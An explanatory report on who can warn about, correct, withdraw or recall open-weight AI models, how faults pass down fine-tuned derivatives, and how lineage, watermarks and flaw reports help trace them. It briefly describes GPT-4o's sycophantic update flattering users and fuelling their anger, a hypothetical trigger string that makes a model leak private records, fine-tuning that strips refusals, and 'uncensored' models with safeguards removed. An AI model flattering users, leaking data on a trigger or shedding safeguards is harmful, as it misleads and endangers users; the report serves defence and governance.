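# Who can fix, patch or withdraw an AI model after its weights have been released

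## How releasing a model's weights changes who can fix it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI have all released such models, and other people have adapted them into many more. When an open-weight model has a fault, its developer cannot repair the copies that others hold. Repair therefore depends on several parties, each of which controls only some of the copies.

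### From one file to many copies

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights, which are also numbers, over many layers of arithmetic to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The model's knowledge and behavior, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are stored in the weights. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes. Anyone who has that file and some free software can run the model with no connection to its developer.

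The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with advisers from about 30 countries, describes a scale of model release. The scale runs from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally to weights published with the training data and code. Most models loosely called "open source" fall short of that last level because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the data and training code. People who download the weights can therefore change the model but cannot rebuild it.

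Most copies start on Hugging Face, the main site for storing and sharing models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. That figure is a poor guide to the number of copies in use. Automated systems inflate it by repeatedly downloading the same file. But a company that downloads a model once and loads it onto all its servers adds only one download, and the figure excludes other channels, such as the platform ModelScope.

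Many people who download a model then modify it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, such as a company's support transcripts, and produces either a full new set of weights or a small add-on file used with the original. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits. Using four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the 16-gigabyte file to about four gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Anyone who modifies a model can upload the result under a new name, and others can then modify that version.

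*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, maps these family trees. One IBM model has 146 derivatives, and other families are considerably larger. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining (more of the broad training that comes first) for 16%, and quantised models for 4%. It also reports that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them. In those cases, a fix to the original model has to pass through at least two other developers before it reaches the model people are using.

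### The same fault in a closed and an open-weight model

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which it served through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour was not what it intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or know about either change.

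Something similar happened in April 2026 with Claude Code, a programming assistant, though the problem was poor quality rather than harmful behaviour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to shorten answers, found that it made coding worse, and removed it for all three affected models on 20 April. Central control was less help in detecting problems. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints about the product in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use or tests.

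Suppose the sycophantic model had instead been gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. OpenAI could have posted a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the system prompt on servers it didn't run, seen the conversations on them, or restored an earlier version on anyone else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the same two models. OpenAI reverted GPT-4o, but it had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

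Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are public, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They add that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI produced with the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

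The word "wholesale" matters here, because whoever holds a copy can still fix that copy. Bengio and colleagues also regard removal from the big platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones.

The benefits of release come from the same loss of central control. Outside researchers can inspect the model without going through its developer. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines. A small firm can adapt the model for a language that its maker ignored, and compete with larger companies without paying for training from scratch. Release also gives some protection against bad updates. OpenAI's faulty version reached ChatGPT users automatically, as did the repair, whereas people who run a downloaded model get only the changes they choose.

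Governments are now weighing this trade-off. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and that OpenAI and Google signed later. Safety advocates worry that users can sometimes strip the guardrails from a model on their own disks.

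### Who can reach which copies

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a general-purpose model called Alder and publishes the weights. A software firm fine-tunes Alder on customer-service conversations and uploads the result as Alder-Support. A furniture retailer downloads Alder-Support, runs it on its own servers and uses it for the chat window on its website.

Alder's maker is the original developer. It controls the page from which people download Alder and any paid service it runs, but it usually has no list of who holds other copies. The software firm is a modifier and is in the same position with Alder-Support. The hosting platform stores both files and can take down either. It can also take down copies that strangers have re-uploaded, which the developer and the firm cannot remove on their own. It cannot directly change or remove copies that people have already downloaded. Partnership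 on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, points out that enforcement relies on user logins and so works better against people who upload models than against people who download them.

An inference provider runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. It can swap the weights, add a filter or switch the model off for its own customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. The retailer is a deployer and has the same powers over the copy in its own product, even if nobody on its staff understands the model. The customer asking about a late sofa is the end user, who can complain or leave. Someone who runs Alder at home for their own use is both deployer and end user. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main points of control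 that remain after release.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. Partnership on AI notes that a platform that both stores models and runs them online can monitor their use much as an application developer can. Models are much easier to repair when most of their use passes through such central servers, which seems to be more common for larger models. Alibaba's Qwen family dominates Lambert and Brand's download counts, chiefly because of its small models. But on OpenRouter, a service through which people use models on remote servers, DeepSeek's much larger models led in January 2026 with 31% of open-model traffic. Few people own the hardware for the largest models, so a handful of inference providers may be able to correct a good part of their use, whereas no central provider can do this for a small model running on thousands of laptops.

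### Four acts of remedy

Public discussion often confuses four possible responses to a fault in a model. *Warning* means telling the holders of copies about the fault and what they can do about it. *Correcting* means changing the model's behaviour, either with a corrected version, which replaces the weights or their accompanying files, or with a safety patch, a small add-on or weight change that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Withdrawing* means ending the supply of new copies. *Recalling* means getting existing copies returned, disabled or taken out of use. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of withdrawal and recall.

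Correcting a model takes two steps, making a fix and applying it. When the model is closed, the same company does both. Once the weights are released, anyone with the skill can make a fix, but each holder has to apply it to their own copy, and holders who don't hear about the fix won't apply it.

A platform can withdraw a model by no longer hosting it, but this does not recall the copies people have already downloaded, which still run. Partnership on AI advises developers and platforms to adopt policies "to recall a model", including criteria for when to stop hosting it. It acknowledges in the same guidance that original developers cannot effectively decommission the systems others have built on their weights.

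### Three kinds of fault

Who should act depends on where the fault came from. Suppose Alder reveals any private material it has been given, such as order records, when a user pastes in a certain odd string of characters. Fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness, so Alder-Support and the retailer's chat window do the same. This is an *inherited fault*, meaning harmful behaviour passed on from a base model to its derivatives.

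The original developer is the natural party to fix an inherited fault, because its repair could serve every model derived from the original and it may be the only party able to retrain the model from scratch. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper that argues for fully open models, explains that someone who has only the weights can keep using the model and train it further, but rebuilding it on a different mixture of data takes materials that the developer may never have released. The holder also has no guarantee that the developer will keep publishing improved versions.

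Yet the developer cannot complete the fix alone either. After the developer publishes a corrected Alder, the software firm has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, test the result and upload it, and the retailer has to notice the new version and install it. If the software firm has closed down, the fix does not reach the retailer, which can only block the odd string with its own filter. The retailer would be wise to add that filter on the first afternoon anyway. The problem becomes more serious as more products are built on the same model. Tse and colleagues warn of correlated failures when a large share of applications are built on a few base models, and Lambert and Brand found that Qwen models alone were the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026.

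In a different version of the story, Alder refuses to explain which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, but Alder-Support answers the question. The software firm trained Alder-Support on thousands of polite transcripts in which the agent always helps, and this training weakened the model's tendency to refuse. This is an *introduced fault*, one that a modifier causes unintentionally. Tse and colleagues note that harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training in this way. The software firm is better placed to fix the fault than Alder's developer, which may never have heard of Alder-Support and whose own weights behave properly. A new release of Alder would not help if the firm fine-tuned it on the same transcripts.

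In simple cases, the retailer can tell an inherited fault from an introduced one by asking Alder and Alder-Support the same question. Other cases are open to argument. If almost any fine-tuning removes Alder's refusals, the firm can fairly say that the weakness came with the model, and the developer can reply that the firm should have tested what it shipped.

In the last version of the story, somebody downloads Alder-Support, trains out its refusals and uploads an "uncensored" edition, which fraudsters use to impersonate the retailer's staff. This is a *removed safeguard*. The modifier wanted this behaviour and will not repair it, and people who sought out that edition will not install a correction. Improving Alder would not help either. The remaining remedy is for the hosting platform, and any inference provider that runs the model, to stop supplying it. The retailer has nothing to fix in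 its own copy, but it can warn its customers about the fraud.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Most users of these models don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can do it and everyone else can download the result. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse, and suggests that misuse may require public-safety measures that go beyond the model and its makers.

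Whatever the kind of fault, each party's direct power stops at the copies that it supplies or runs:

| Party | Warn | Correct | Withdraw | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Readers of its notices; customers of its own service | Its own service; files that people download from now on | Its own download page and service | Only copies on its own servers |
| Modifier | Readers of its notices | Its own derivative, for later downloads | Its own download page | Only copies on its own servers |
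| Hosting platform | Visitors to the model's page | None, unless it also runs the model | Every copy on its site | None after download |
| Inference provider | Its customers | Copies on its servers | Its own service | Copies on its servers |
| Deployer | Users of its product | Copies that it runs; filters around any others | Its own product | Copies that it runs |
| End user | The deployer, by complaining | Only a copy on their own machine | None | Only a copy on their own machine |

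## Tracing which models descend from a faulty one

Suppose Alder's developer confirms that a certain odd string makes the model reveal private material. Posting a corrected Alder helps people who download the new version. To help users of Alder-Support, either the developer needs to know that Alder-Support exists, or the firm behind it needs to know that the warning about Alder also applies to its own model. Lineage is the record of which model came from which, and once a fault is confirmed in one model, people can use that record to identify others to test.

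The search can also run upwards. If the retailer is the first to notice the fault, in Alder-Support, someone should test Alder next. If Alder has the fault, all its other derivatives may have it too. If it doesn't, the search narrows to models made from Alder-Support. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) stresses that knowing two models are related is not enough to tell anyone where to look, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so a weakness can pass from parent to child but not back. The paper cites 2025 research on adversarial prompts, which are inputs crafted to defeat a model's safeguards. That research found that prompts crafted against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts crafted against unrelated models.

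### A trait that passed through ten generations

A model descended from a faulty one may have the same fault, but descent alone does not prove it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a harmless trait would last down a chain of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that taught it to favour owls. This model then continued 30,000 random number sequences, and a filter discarded every answer that contained anything but digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the remaining numbers. That copy generated numbers for the next one, and so on to generation ten. They ran three chains.

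The preference for owls passed to later models, even though no model after the first saw the word "owl" in training. On 20 questions asking for a choice of animal, the three owl-trained models mentioned owls every time, and the original Qwen model never did. Models mentioned owls 55.6% of the time in generation one and 21.1% in generation ten.

A more serious problem for testing is that a model can still carry a trait that it doesn't show under the test conditions. The researchers had trained every generation under Qwen's default system prompt. When they removed that prompt, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls once in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction that the owl training had pushed the first models. The researchers then added a tenth-generation model's shift to an untouched copy of Qwen, again with no system prompt. At the strongest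 setting, that copy mentioned owls in 19% of its answers on average across the three chains, and in 35% for one of them.

These percentages don't measure how often a fault survives ordinary fine-tuning. In an ordinary chain, each modifier starts from the previous modifier's weights and trains on new material. Here, every generation started from the same clean Qwen model and learned only from its predecessor's numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning might preserve a fault better, because the child begins with the faulty weights, or erase it sooner, because the new data are unrelated to it. The experiment cannot show which. It also covers only one benign trait in one small model, and the researchers picked two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter.

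The design does point to a gap in lineage records. Each of these models was fine-tuned from the same Qwen release, so a family tree based on weights would show them all as siblings. The trait was passed on through the training data, which such a tree omits.

### What modifiers declare

Most lineage information comes from the people who modify models. Someone who uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a base-model tag, which also records whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on file), a quantised copy or a merge. The site uses these tags to display a model tree. The uploader can also add a model card, which describes the model's origin, uses and limits. Ogawa and colleagues note that naming the parent is optional and that no mechanism exists to check the answer. An honest modifier can leave the field blank or name the wrong version, and a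 third party can re-upload a model without its history.

The declared family trees are mostly wide and shallow. IBM's model had 146 derivatives, 18 of them direct children. Thirteen of those 18 were quantised copies, and only two had children of their own. Across Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 191,072 direct fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. A few families span nearly 40 generations. This shape is fairly helpful to a developer who needs to send a warning, because most declared descendants are one step away.

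The records get worse further down the tree. About 67% of all models have a model card, but a child's card is on average half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Models with no declared relatives are also much more likely to have no card, so a missing declaration is weak evidence that a model has no parent. The trees also don't connect models that one developer trained separately at different sizes. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as two unrelated families, although both could have a fault that came from shared training data.

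Gaps in these records matter because derivatives account for about two-fifths of the downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. That share covers 2,875 of the most popular models. The platform's metadata often did not list a model's parents, so the researchers hired annotators to search model cards, papers and code repositories. They also found that over 22% of recent downloads came from lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats. A developer that reached those three could get a corrected version to many people who never visit its own page.

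Few people follow the trail for long. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 producers, who publish models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the consumers traced lineage beyond the immediate parent. The respondents could name several obstacles:

| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Consumers |
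|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across platforms | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Overlapping adaptations that are hard to disentangle | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derivatives not clearly linked to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage information | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Producers seem to leave models poorly documented more from haste than from secrecy. Nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, while about a tenth said the same of proprietary details about the base model. To check what a model was based on, 60% of producers relied on the platform's tags and cards, and 24% inspected the weights or audited the model by hand. Only about one in seven in either group used a lineage tool.

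The survey also asked what people do when they learn that a parent model has a bias or security flaw. Both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on systematically identifying which of their models were affected. One producer's answer was to "run targeted evaluations on my model". That is sensible if the producer has heard about the flaw and knows what to test for, but it doesn't help if they have forgotten which model theirs came from. The sample is small, and only about 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited consumers replied. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to reply, so the true tracing rates are probably even lower.

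### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Where the declarations are missing or doubtful, investigators can look for evidence in the models themselves. The most direct method, which requires the weight files of both models, is to treat each set of weights as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately from random starting points have dissimilar weights even if they behave alike.

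Comparing models' weights can be a very effective way to trace which models are related. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees of models and linked the models by the distance between their weights. This recovered every parent-child link but didn't show which model in each pair was the parent. An earlier method called MoTHer infers the direction of each link from differences in the kurtosis of the models' weights, a statistic that describes how much of a distribution lies in its extreme values.

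Heavier changes to a model can make its parent harder to identify from its weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops in two weight-based measures on some extensively fine-tuned models. Combining models can also hide some of the parents, depending on the method. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that when a model was made by combining the weights of three parents, direct comparison of weights gave a similarity of about 0.999 with each one. For FuseLLM-7B, which combines three models through their outputs, the similarity was 0.9997 with Llama 2 but 0.02 with the second parent and zero with the third. An investigator using weights alone would have missed two of the three models from which FuseLLM-7B could have inherited a fault. *AttnDiff*'s method, which compares the models' attention (how they weigh different parts of a text against each other), gave a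 similarity of about 0.8 for both missing parents.

Some people will also lie about a model's ancestry. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who disguises a stolen model and an impostor who claims to have made the parent of somebody else's model. In its test, a trusted authority subtracts the child's weights from the alleged parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent started training from. This produces a third model that represents only what fine-tuning changed. The authority then runs all three models on the same probe inputs and turns their responses into vectors. If the descent is real, the parent's vector should roughly equal the sum of the child's and the third model's.

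According to the paper's theorem, a model descended from another must pass the test, so a clear failure is stronger evidence against descent than a pass is for it. The test needs both models' weights, the parent's starting weights and a suitable set of probes. The authors expect an owner to supply these and a court to help obtain them. That may suit an ownership dispute, but it is a slow way to find everyone who should receive a security warning.

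Hosting platforms are well placed to run the simpler comparisons because they already hold the files. Nobody outside a company can run them on a model it offers only through a website or a programming interface.

### Comparing what models write

An investigator can instead compare the answers those models give. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave the same 600 prompts, drawn from six standard test sets, to each of 305 models. A separate embedding model converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" came out close together. The researchers joined each model's 600 lists end to end and compressed the result with a fixed random projection, which shortens lists while roughly preserving the distances between them. They call the resulting short list the model's DNA. By their definition, the distance between two models' DNA must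 stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the models' behaviour, so models that act alike have similar DNA.

To test this, the team took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face's model tree listed as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right about 92 to 93% of the time, depending on the embedding model. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, was between 0.979 and 0.992. PhyloLM, an earlier method that also compares models' outputs, scored 0.788. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as real questions.

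The method also filled some gaps in the record. The model cards for Orca-2-13b, from Microsoft, and Vicuna-7b-v1.1, from the research group LMSYS, list Llama as the base without specifying the version. The method grouped Vicuna with the plain Llama models and Orca with the chat versions. If someone found a fault in the chat version alone, Orca would be the first of the two to test.

The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well the method can trace a faulty model's descendants. Each test round used only about 33 pairs, and two models drawn at random from 305 usually belong to different families, which makes them easy to tell apart. Finding the right parent among several close relatives is harder, and the distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which came first. Fine-tuning also changes a model's DNA. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics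 examples shifted it by 0.69, and training on 10,000 shifted it by 0.80. Most of the pattern remained recognisable, but the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. Output comparison is best used to narrow thousands of models to a family worth closer inspection.

### Rebuilding the tree from probabilities

Ogawa and colleagues' own method, TRACE-Edge, identifies which model is the parent and which is the child without using the weights. It needs each model's log-likelihoods, which measure the probability the model assigns to a given text, and some programming interfaces return them. Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of the training examples, and a child inherits its parent's increases.

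Suppose the software firm makes Alder-Support by training Alder on customer-service transcripts, and a travel company then trains Alder-Support on translations to make Alder-Travel. An investigator with all three models, but no record of who made what from what, takes some examples of each task. For every ordered pair of models, the investigator subtracts the candidate parent's average log-likelihood on a task from the candidate child's. The figures for Alder-Travel might come out like this:

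| Candidate parent | Gain on customer service | Gain on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Support | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Alder | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A true parent should differ from its child only on the task on which the child was last trained. The score is therefore the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the lowest figure, whichever is greater. Alder-Support scores well as the parent of Alder-Travel because almost all the difference between them is in translation. Alder scores badly because it lacks both rounds of training. If the investigator instead tests Alder-Travel as the parent of Alder-Support, the figures become −0.02 and −0.60 and the score falls to −0.62. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

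In tests on the 25 trees, TRACE-Edge named the correct parent for 74.0% of models when the researchers used the actual training examples, and for 55.8% when they used similar examples that the models had not seen in training. Naming the root as every model's parent would have been correct for 31.7%, and linking models by the similarity of their outputs was correct for 50.7% with the unseen examples. TRACE-Edge's accuracy varied a good deal between families. On trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, it was 23.3% with unseen examples, worse than naming the root each time.

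The lower overall figure is the relevant one for tracing faults, since modifiers usually keep their training data private. Even that figure applies to an investigator who knows the root and every fine-tuning task, and has every model in the family. The test trees had seven or nine models, and the method does not handle merges. When the weights are public, comparing them is clearly better. TRACE-Edge is more useful when a contractor or inference provider runs the model and refuses to hand over the weights.

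### Marks placed before release

A developer can make a model's descendants easier to trace by building a mark into the model before anyone downloads it. One kind of mark, a watermark, appears in the text the model writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words and test whether there are more than chance would explain. The operator of a closed model can apply this rule as the model picks each word. Anyone running an open-weight model could switch the rule off, so its developer has to train the preference into the weights.

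*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested such watermarks against four common modifications: quantising, pruning (setting some weights to zero), merging and fine-tuning. Most watermarks survived some of these, but none survived all four. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage and tried to reduce it. Before the model was modified, a detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary texts caught about 98% of watermarked ones. After the model was fine-tuned on German or mathematics, the detector caught roughly 15 to 25% of watermarked texts in that subject and 28 to 40% of those in other subjects.

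To protect the watermark against merging, the team blended the model with its unmarked original in random proportions at each training step and adjusted the weights so that the blend would still carry the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. It also helped with types of merging that the training had not included.

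A watermark detection rate of 15% would be far too low to establish who wrote a single paragraph. It could still show that one model descends from another, because an investigator can ask a suspect model for as many texts as needed. Out of 500 texts, a descendant with that rate would trigger about 75 detections, whereas an unrelated model would trigger about five.

The other kind of mark, a fingerprint, is usually a secret prompt to which the developer has taught the model a fixed reply. An investigator sends the prompt to a suspect model and checks the answer. *KinGuard* (2026), *DNF* (2026) and *ForgetMark* (2026) each propose a new type of fingerprint and test how well it lasts. The first two also give results for older types:

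| Fingerprint | After more fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| HashChain, triggered by natural-sounding prompts | Success falls to 0% (*DNF*) | Largely gone at about an even mix (*DNF*) |
| IF, triggered by rare tokens | Success stays at 100% (*DNF*) | Survives well (*DNF*); a version called IF-SFT disappears quickly (*KinGuard*) |
| KinGuard, taught as knowledge instead of a fixed reply | Outlasts the rival methods tested (*KinGuard*) | Success stays near 100% (*KinGuard*) |
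| ForgetMark, made by having the model unlearn something | Fades as training accumulates (*ForgetMark*) | Resistant (*ForgetMark*) |

The disagreement over IF may come from the test conditions, since *DNF* reports merges of Mistral models and *KinGuard* merged a Llama 2 model with a mathematics model. Each paper also promotes its own design. The fine-tuning was fairly light, as *DNF* used two rounds of 5,000 examples and a company adapting a model for its business might use far more. A developer would be unwise to rely on any of these marks without first testing them on its own model, with the changes its users commonly make.

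A match shows that a model comes from the marked release, but not how many parties modified it in between. If the developer gives each version its own mark, a match can also show whether the model descends from a faulty version. This method can't trace models already in circulation without a mark.

A digital signature only verifies that a file is an unaltered copy of the one the developer released. The developer computes a short code from the contents of the weight file and signs it with a private key, so anyone can check their download against it. Changing a single weight breaks the match, and fine-tuning changes many, so the signature on Alder cannot show that Alder-Support came from it. To document that link, the software firm would have to sign its own statement naming the Alder file it started from.

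An AI bill of materials is a standard place for such a statement. It lists a model's parents, training data and other dependencies in machine-readable form, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components. With complete bills, the retailer's software could match a warning about Alder to its chat window without anyone there knowing the history. SPDX 3.0, a standard for software bills, already has a version for AI. Ajibode and colleagues report that AI bills are not yet widely adopted or well supported by tools, and that they are hard to produce because the information they need is often missing.

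Demand for bills of materials is uneven. Consumers in the survey put compulsory disclosure of a model's dependencies among the three measures that would help most. Producers, who would have to disclose this information, preferred standard names, consistent version numbers and a visual map of lineage. A bill can also contain only what its author knows. If the software firm started from an unlabelled copy of Alder, the entry for the parent model will be blank or wrong, and anyone who builds on Alder-Support will copy the mistake.

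## Corrected versions, warnings and withdrawal by the original developer

Even with a good list of Alder's descendants, its developer has to learn that the odd string exists, find out why it works, make new files and persuade users to install them. The company behind a closed model can do nearly all of this on its own. Alder's developer controls only the second and third steps, and depends on people it may never have met for the first and last.

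### Hearing about the fault

The developer cannot see conversations on other people's machines, so it mostly learns about faults when somebody reports them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, examines this problem using three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Deployers can see more, but they have reasons not to share it. Their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally disclose, they may have promised privacy to business customers, and they gain little by publicising a failure. Participants also asked who is responsible for remedying an incident once somebody has found it, which the report lists as an open question.

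Developers can get some indirect signals of problems with a released model. Tse and colleagues suggest that they watch for abuse on comparable closed services, test derivatives on public platforms and share early warnings with one another, but acknowledge that developers would still not see most use. A developer that also sells access to its own model can learn a little more, because its customers will probably encounter any fault that derivatives inherit from the model.

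If a customer of the furniture retailer pastes in the odd string, sees somebody else's order and complains, the retailer has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent channels for reporting AI flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them and accepted reports only about their own products. The other eight, run by bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the AI Incident Database, took reports about any system. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that these channels existed.

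The researchers also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, although eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. Someone who found a flaw in several models had to fill in a separate form for each developer.

The team built a single form to replace this routine, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read. When the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer to the list of recipients, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The person reporting decides whether to send the report. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Meta, Google and Hugging Face, and security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found. Nobody has yet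 measured whether the system leads to faster repairs.

It also has a gap for open-weight models. If the retailer names Alder-Support in the form, the report should go to the software firm, but Alder's developer may not hear about it. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a design that could be extended to cover these flaws. A coordination centre would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to "Llama 3.3". The software firm could subscribe to "Alder" and hear about faults in the parent of its own model. Reports about Alder-Support could also reach Alder's developer, provided that someone had recorded Alder as the parent.

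### Finding the cause and making the repair

A report is useful only if the developer can reproduce the fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. A fault in a downloaded model has more possible causes. The retailer might be running a four-bit copy made by someone else, with a system prompt it wrote itself, in software that formats conversations wrongly. Alder's developer can test its own release with the same string, but if the fault doesn't appear, it needs the retailer's files and settings to investigate further.

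The easiest faults to repair are in the small files that accompany the weights. One such file, the chat template, puts a conversation into the format the model learned in training, with markers showing where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. If a faulty template lets a user's message pass for part of the system prompt, the developer can correct a few lines and publish a new file of a few kilobytes. But some converted formats pack the template into the same file as the weights, so people using those copies have to wait for whoever converted them to issue a new version.

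If the fault is in the weights, the developer has to train the model further, then check that the string no longer works and that nothing else has got worse. Holders of an eight-billion-weight model then have to download another 16 gigabytes, unless a safety patch is enough.

Publishing the repair can also help attackers, a problem that developers of closed models mostly avoid. OpenAI can fix a flaw in ChatGPT before anyone describes it in public. Alder's developer has to tell holders why they should update, and attackers can learn from the same notice which copies are worth attacking. Even a vague notice helps them, since they can compare the old files with the new. A sensible compromise is to warn the main inference providers and the largest modifiers in private, give them a few days and then publish. The developer has to know who these recipients are, and each one added makes a leak more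 likely. Recipients also want to know whether the flaw is already public, because if it is, there is no point in waiting. Only two of the 12 systems in the survey included this question, Google's and the one run by CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Getting the new files onto other people's machines

Downloaded weights have no update channel like the one a phone maker operates. They are a file on a disk, and nothing in the file contacts the developer. The developer can post a notice on the model's page, write to its own customers and hope that others pass the news on. If it required people to register before downloading, it can also email them, but that won't reach anyone who got the model from somebody else.

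Many programs fetch a model by name from Hugging Face when they start, instead of keeping a permanent copy. If the developer replaces the files on the model's existing page, these programs can pick up the corrected version the next time they check, without any decision by their owners. This is close to an automatic update, but it doesn't happen if the developer publishes the correction under a new name, such as Alder-1.1, because the programs keep fetching the old version.

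A programmer can pin a model by specifying one exact revision, which the program then keeps loading even if the developer changes the model's page. This protects the program from bad updates, including malicious ones from someone who has broken into the developer's account. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), though nothing enforces it. Careful users who pin their models are therefore the least likely to receive a correction without looking for it.

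Developers of ordinary software have largely solved this problem. They specify the exact version of each package they depend on, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check those versions against lists of known flaws and propose updates. Nguyen and colleagues found that the equivalents for AI models either do not exist or are immature, so a program that loads a model with a known flaw triggers no alert.

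One proposal is to put a warning into the function that downloads models. Programs written with different toolkits, including Keras, TensorFlow and Ultralytics, turned out to rely on the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models, so a warning or approval step there would reach users of all of them. It would be the nearest thing open-weight models have to a push channel, but Hugging Face would have to build it, and it couldn't reach a program that loads its copy from a local disk.

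A correction on Alder's original page doesn't change mirrored copies. Anyone can re-upload the model under another account, and companies often keep internal copies so that their products don't fail when an outside website does. Converted copies present the same problem on a larger scale, so apart from the inference providers, Alder's developer should probably write to the three big converting organisations first.

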